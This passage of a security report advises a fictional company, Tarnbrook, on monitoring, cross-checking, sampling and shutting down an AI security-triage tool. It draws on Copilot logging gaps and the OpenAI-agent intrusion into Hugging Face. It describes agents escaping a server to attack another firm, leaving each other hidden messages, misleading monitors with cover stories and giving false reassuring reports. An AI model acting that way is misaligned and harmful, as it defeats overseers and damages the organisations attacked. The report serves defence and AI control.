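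Other sources support the main points, although Korman is the only source for Microsoft's side of the conversation. Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirmed that the records now included the files Copilot had reviewed. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft knew of the flaw for months and didn't inform the public. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case as an incident but describes no specific harm, though any harm would be hard to find with entries missing from the log.

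Even when logging works, an investigator who searches only for the usual file-access events will miss Copilot's access to a file, because the logs record it as a Copilot interaction.

Datadog found a second gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes four administrative changes that left no record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One removed an agent's sign-in requirement, and another turned off the logging of its conversations. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to the public, turned off its conversation log and extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes.

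Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. When Datadog tested again in November, two no longer appeared reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem, but Knowles reported that it remained. So a SOC can't assume that logging still works because it once passed a test.

Her method is simple enough for Tarnbrook to copy. She made each change on a test agent, waited 24 hours for slow records to arrive, and searched for the expected entry. Tarnbrook could run this test for every event in its alarm table, both monthly and after every product update. For an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, the tester should also vary the wording, since the Copilot gap appeared only with certain requests.

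Other systems can fill part of a gap in the logs. Knowles points out that sign-in logs still showed who had used Copilot Studio during the affected weeks, but not what they changed.

### Comparing the tool's account with outside records

Once a day, ordinary software should compare the tool's list of its actions with the records from the gateway and the EDR system. Suppose the tool and the gateway each list 14 isolations, but the EDR system lists 15 under the gateway's credential. The extra isolation didn't go through the gateway, so somebody may have copied the credential. If the EDR system lists only 13, one isolation may have failed, or the EDR system may not have logged it.

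The software should compare the details as well as the totals, because isolating laptop 212 and isolating the finance director's laptop each count as one isolation. In the Ghostjacking demonstration, the domain name service's own change history would have contradicted the agent's reassuring report.

Searches need the same comparison. If the reader lists three searches for an alert and the SIEM recorded 40, an investigator should look at the other 37. They may be harmless retries or an intruder's searches for passwords.

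Comparing the records can't reveal a harmful action that appears correctly in all of them. If a misled tool isolates the wrong laptop through the normal route, the records will all match. Someone has to check whether the action was justified, both in the approval process and in random reviews.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion took to detect and reconstruct

Detecting and reconstructing an intrusion can take a lot of work even when the victim already uses AI for both, as it did when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models didn't take over Hugging Face's AI security tool.

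Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and that a combination of signals from this system revealed the intrusion. AI triage therefore helped, but people didn't learn of the danger soon enough. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several systems, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but these were never connected or given a high enough severity. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the AI did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

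Either way, the weak point was getting a signal to a person. By noze's daily counts, about 11,600 of the 17,600 recovered actions also took place on a Saturday and Sunday, a bad time to reach people. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, argues that its existing rules already watch for the behaviour involved in the attack, such as credential theft and movement between groups of servers. Vendors often make such claims after an incident, and this one doesn't show that the rules would have stopped the attack. But it does support having a few fixed rules that can alert a person directly. One of the lessons in OpenAI's August 2026 report on the incident is similar: prevention, detection and mitigation should be independent of one another.

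Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a technical timeline of the attack from July 9 to 13. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company identified the 17,600 actions by matching some of the intruder's logs against records from its own systems. It had recovered those logs, while stopping the attack, from an outside server that the intruder used as a base. Few victims get the intruder's logs, so Tarnbrook shouldn't expect to reconstruct an attack this fully.

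The intruder had compressed and encoded much of its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets the team eventually found. The others turned up after the team worked out the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the other three-quarters would still have worked. A SOC that keeps only summaries would not have the original records to search again.

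AI agents did most of the analysis, and Hugging Face says they finished in hours what would usually take days. The team first tried models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

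Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, describes two public repositories where the intruder had stored files. The vendor listed 544 files and retrieved 510. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but investigators can compare them with the companies' own accounts.

### Decoy accounts and credentials

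A decoy is an account, password or machine that has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at SANS and a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face intrusion, recommends using decoys widely because, he says, the intruder's early probes each looked too minor to investigate, and AI agents can't easily tell real credentials from fake ones. A single sign-in with a decoy password can justify waking an analyst.

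A decoy for an AI security tool should set off an alarm when somebody uses it, not when the tool reads about it, because the tool has good reasons to read about it. Tarnbrook's reader can look up every account in the directory, including a fake administrator's, but nobody should sign in as that administrator. Likewise, if a decoy laptop can't raise alerts, the actor should never receive a request to isolate it.

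Tarnbrook could also place a fake password in one of the reader's log sources, where masking should hide it from the model. If somebody later tried the password, either the masking had failed or an intruder had found another way to read that log. A different password in each source would show which source the intruder had read, much as the markers did in testing.

The list of decoys must be kept where the tool can't read it. If the list were in a support ticket, an intruder could mislead the tool into revealing it. The monitoring system should also ignore the tool's assessment of a decoy alert, because an intruder could use a cover story to get the tool to dismiss the alert.

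Lee bases his recommendation on one incident, and neither he nor Hugging Face has published data on how often decoys catch intruders. Still, decoys are easy to set up, and a well-hidden one should cause few false alarms. They don't detect intruders who never touch them, so they can't replace the other checks.

### Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts

These alarms won't catch a cover story that leads the tool to label a real attack harmless, because mislabeling an attack involves no forbidden request. Analysts at Tarnbrook approve closing about 900 alerts a day, many in groups, so most aren't checked individually. Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts can reveal mistakes.

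Suppose five of the day's 900 closures are wrong. If an analyst reviews a random fraction *f* of the 900, the chance of missing all five is about (1 − *f*)⁵. With a 10% sample, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of including at least one is 41%. Over five days with five wrong closures each, the chance of including at least one rises to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. For a 90% chance in a single day, Tarnbrook would have to review about 37% of that day's closures.

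| Daily sample | Staff time at one minute each | Chance of including a wrong closure in one day | Over five such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (45 alerts) | 45 minutes | 23% | 72% |
| 10% (90 alerts) | 1 hour 30 minutes | 41% | 93% |
| 20% (180 alerts) | 3 hours | 67% | 99.6% |
| 37% (333 alerts) | 5 hours 33 minutes | 90% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the analyst recognises every wrong closure in the sample. At the miss rates in Bono's experiment (17% without the tool's verdict and 46% with a false "harmless" one), an analyst reviewing a 10% sample would find a wrong closure on 35% of days with the verdict hidden and 24% with it visible. Hiding the verdict costs nothing and makes almost as much difference as reviewing 50% more alerts.

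A careful intruder might also need only one wrong closure. The 10% sample would have a 10% chance of including it, so a week of clean samples would prove little. Even if a less careful intruder caused more wrong closures, a day's sample of 90 with no mistakes would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with more than 25 wrong closures that day.

Tarnbrook can improve its chances of catching a wrong closure by reviewing a larger share of the most important alerts. If 60 of the 900 involved servers or administrators' accounts, an analyst could review all 60 and a random 10% of the other 840, which would take 144 minutes a day. If an intruder moved to a server and the tool wrongly closed the resulting alert, an analyst would review it. The program that draws the sample should take the list of alerts from the SIEM, since the tool's own list might leave some out.

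### Shared suppliers and misled monitors

Two products aren't independent if one company supplies both. In the Copilot case, Microsoft ran both the assistant and the audit log, so customers without another record couldn't notice the missing entries. If Tarnbrook bought its AI tool, EDR software and SIEM from the same vendor, an intruder who broke into that vendor might both misuse the tool and alter the records. Buying everything separately costs more and creates more connections to secure. A reasonable compromise is to use one vendor for the main products but keep copies of the records with another company.

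Some vendors propose using a second AI model to supervise the first. According to Patel, the research company Gartner predicts that such "guardian agents" will make up 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if the supervising model checks untrusted text, the same text can mislead both models.

The benefit of a second model depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In Canale's simulation, an attacker could mislead Gemini 4 in 17% of cases. If two models each failed that often and their mistakes were independent, both would fail in about 3% of cases (0.17 × 0.17). If the same cover stories worked on both, the figure would stay at 17%. Canale didn't measure this overlap, and two models with similar training may well share weaknesses. Tarnbrook can reduce the risk by giving the second model only the requests, targets and times, without any text that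 an outsider could have written. The second model then couldn't judge whether the tool had understood the alert, but it also wouldn't see any cover story.

Shah and Kathrotia leave two problems unsolved. An intruder might find a way for the agent to act without being recorded, or might flood the system with so many events that important ones get lost. Comparing records from different systems should help detect unrecorded actions. Tarnbrook can also keep its most serious alarms in a separate queue, so that a flood of minor events doesn't delay them.

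Finally, somebody has to check the monitor, because an administrator of the record store could switch off an alarm or shorten how long records are kept. Any such change should send a message to a manager outside both the SOC and the team that runs the store. Tarnbrook should also ask someone outside the SOC to set off a decoy every month, without warning, and time how long an analyst takes to respond. At Hugging Face, signals existed but the alert didn't reach people in time. A drill like this could have exposed that problem before the attack.

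### Switching the tool off

Some alarms, such as the use of a decoy credential or a request with the tool's token from an unfamiliar address, justify switching the tool off before anyone knows the cause. The Hugging Face post-mortem recommends deciding in advance who may shut an agent down, and Tarnbrook should let the analyst on call shut the tool off without asking a manager. If the shutdown proved unnecessary, an hour without the tool would leave about 38 alerts unsorted, and the SOC could easily sort them later.

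The analyst starts by disabling the tool's identities in the identity provider and blocking the actor at the gateway. Telling the model to stop isn't enough, since an intruder may be sending requests without it. Disabling an account is better than deleting it, because deletion may remove information that investigators need. If a vendor hosts the tool, the analyst must also block the vendor's connection.

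The next step is to revoke the tokens and keys. Disabling an identity prevents it from getting new tokens, but a system that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will still accept existing tokens until they expire. Tarnbrook's tokens last 15 minutes, so one could work for up to 15 minutes after the identity is disabled, unless the receiving systems can reject it sooner. The gateway's EDR credential and any API keys need to be revoked separately, because the identity provider may not control them.

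An intruder may also be able to make new tokens. noze reports that the intruder at Hugging Face found the key the company's systems used to sign identity tokens, and could then create valid ones. Revoking the stolen tokens wouldn't have stopped this. If an intruder may have reached the system that issues Tarnbrook's tokens, the signing key needs replacing too.

The team preserves evidence only after that. Waiting loses little evidence, because the most important records are already in a separate store. The team disconnects the tool's server from the network but leaves it running so specialists can copy its memory. It also saves the text the model read, the model's instructions and the gateway's settings, and suspends any automatic deletion of old records.

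Cleaning up after an incident before finding its cause can leave another way in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI's agents caused an outage on July 4 by misusing a package server, which supplies software components. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted messages the agents had left for one another and repaired the flaw. Within days, agents used a different flaw in the same server to get out and attack Hugging Face. Messages like the ones OpenAI deleted are evidence, so a response team should copy them before deleting anything.

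### Recovering what the tool may have hidden

The SOC then has to undo any changes that could still be hiding the intruder. It compares the current detection rules and exceptions with a saved copy from before the first suspicious event. Tarnbrook's tool can't change rules itself, but analysts may have approved harmful changes that it drafted. After restoring the rules, the SOC runs them on the stored logs. This can reveal attacks that raised no alert because a rule was missing.

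Next, the organization reopens the alerts that the tool called harmless during that period. If the intruder might have had access for five days, that means 4,500 alerts. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 75 hours, so analysts should start with alerts about servers, administrators' accounts and any machine the intruder is known to have used. They should review the alerts without seeing the tool's old verdicts.

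Machines may need to be rebuilt as well as reviewed. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the intruder had left behind test code that looked like software for hiding an intrusion. Rebuilding was more reliable than trying to prove each machine was safe. At Tarnbrook, the tool can no longer run scripts, so the company would probably have fewer machines to rebuild, unless the intruder had also reached machines by another route.

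Meanwhile, the SOC has to work without the tool. Sorting the 900 alerts the tool normally handles would take another 15 hours of staff time a day, the work of about two extra people. Fixed rules can group duplicates and put the most severe alerts first, but Tarnbrook will probably still need staff from other teams or an outside company. It should practise working without the tool for a day every few months. Otherwise, analysts may hesitate to switch it off because they don't know how they would manage.

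A different AI model can help with the investigation if the SOC has prepared one. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in SC Media that defenders who rely entirely on another company's hosted model may find that it refuses to examine the evidence. Tarnbrook could test a downloadable model on samples of real attack data beforehand. That model would also read text written by the intruder, so it should have no permission to change anything.

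Tarnbrook should switch the tool back on only when it knows how the intruder got in, has replaced the credentials and has repeated the tests with the text or method the intruder used. It can restart the reader first, while analysts handle every isolation themselves. If the reader's verdicts compare well with the analysts' for a week, Tarnbrook can restart the actor, limited to isolating one laptop an hour.
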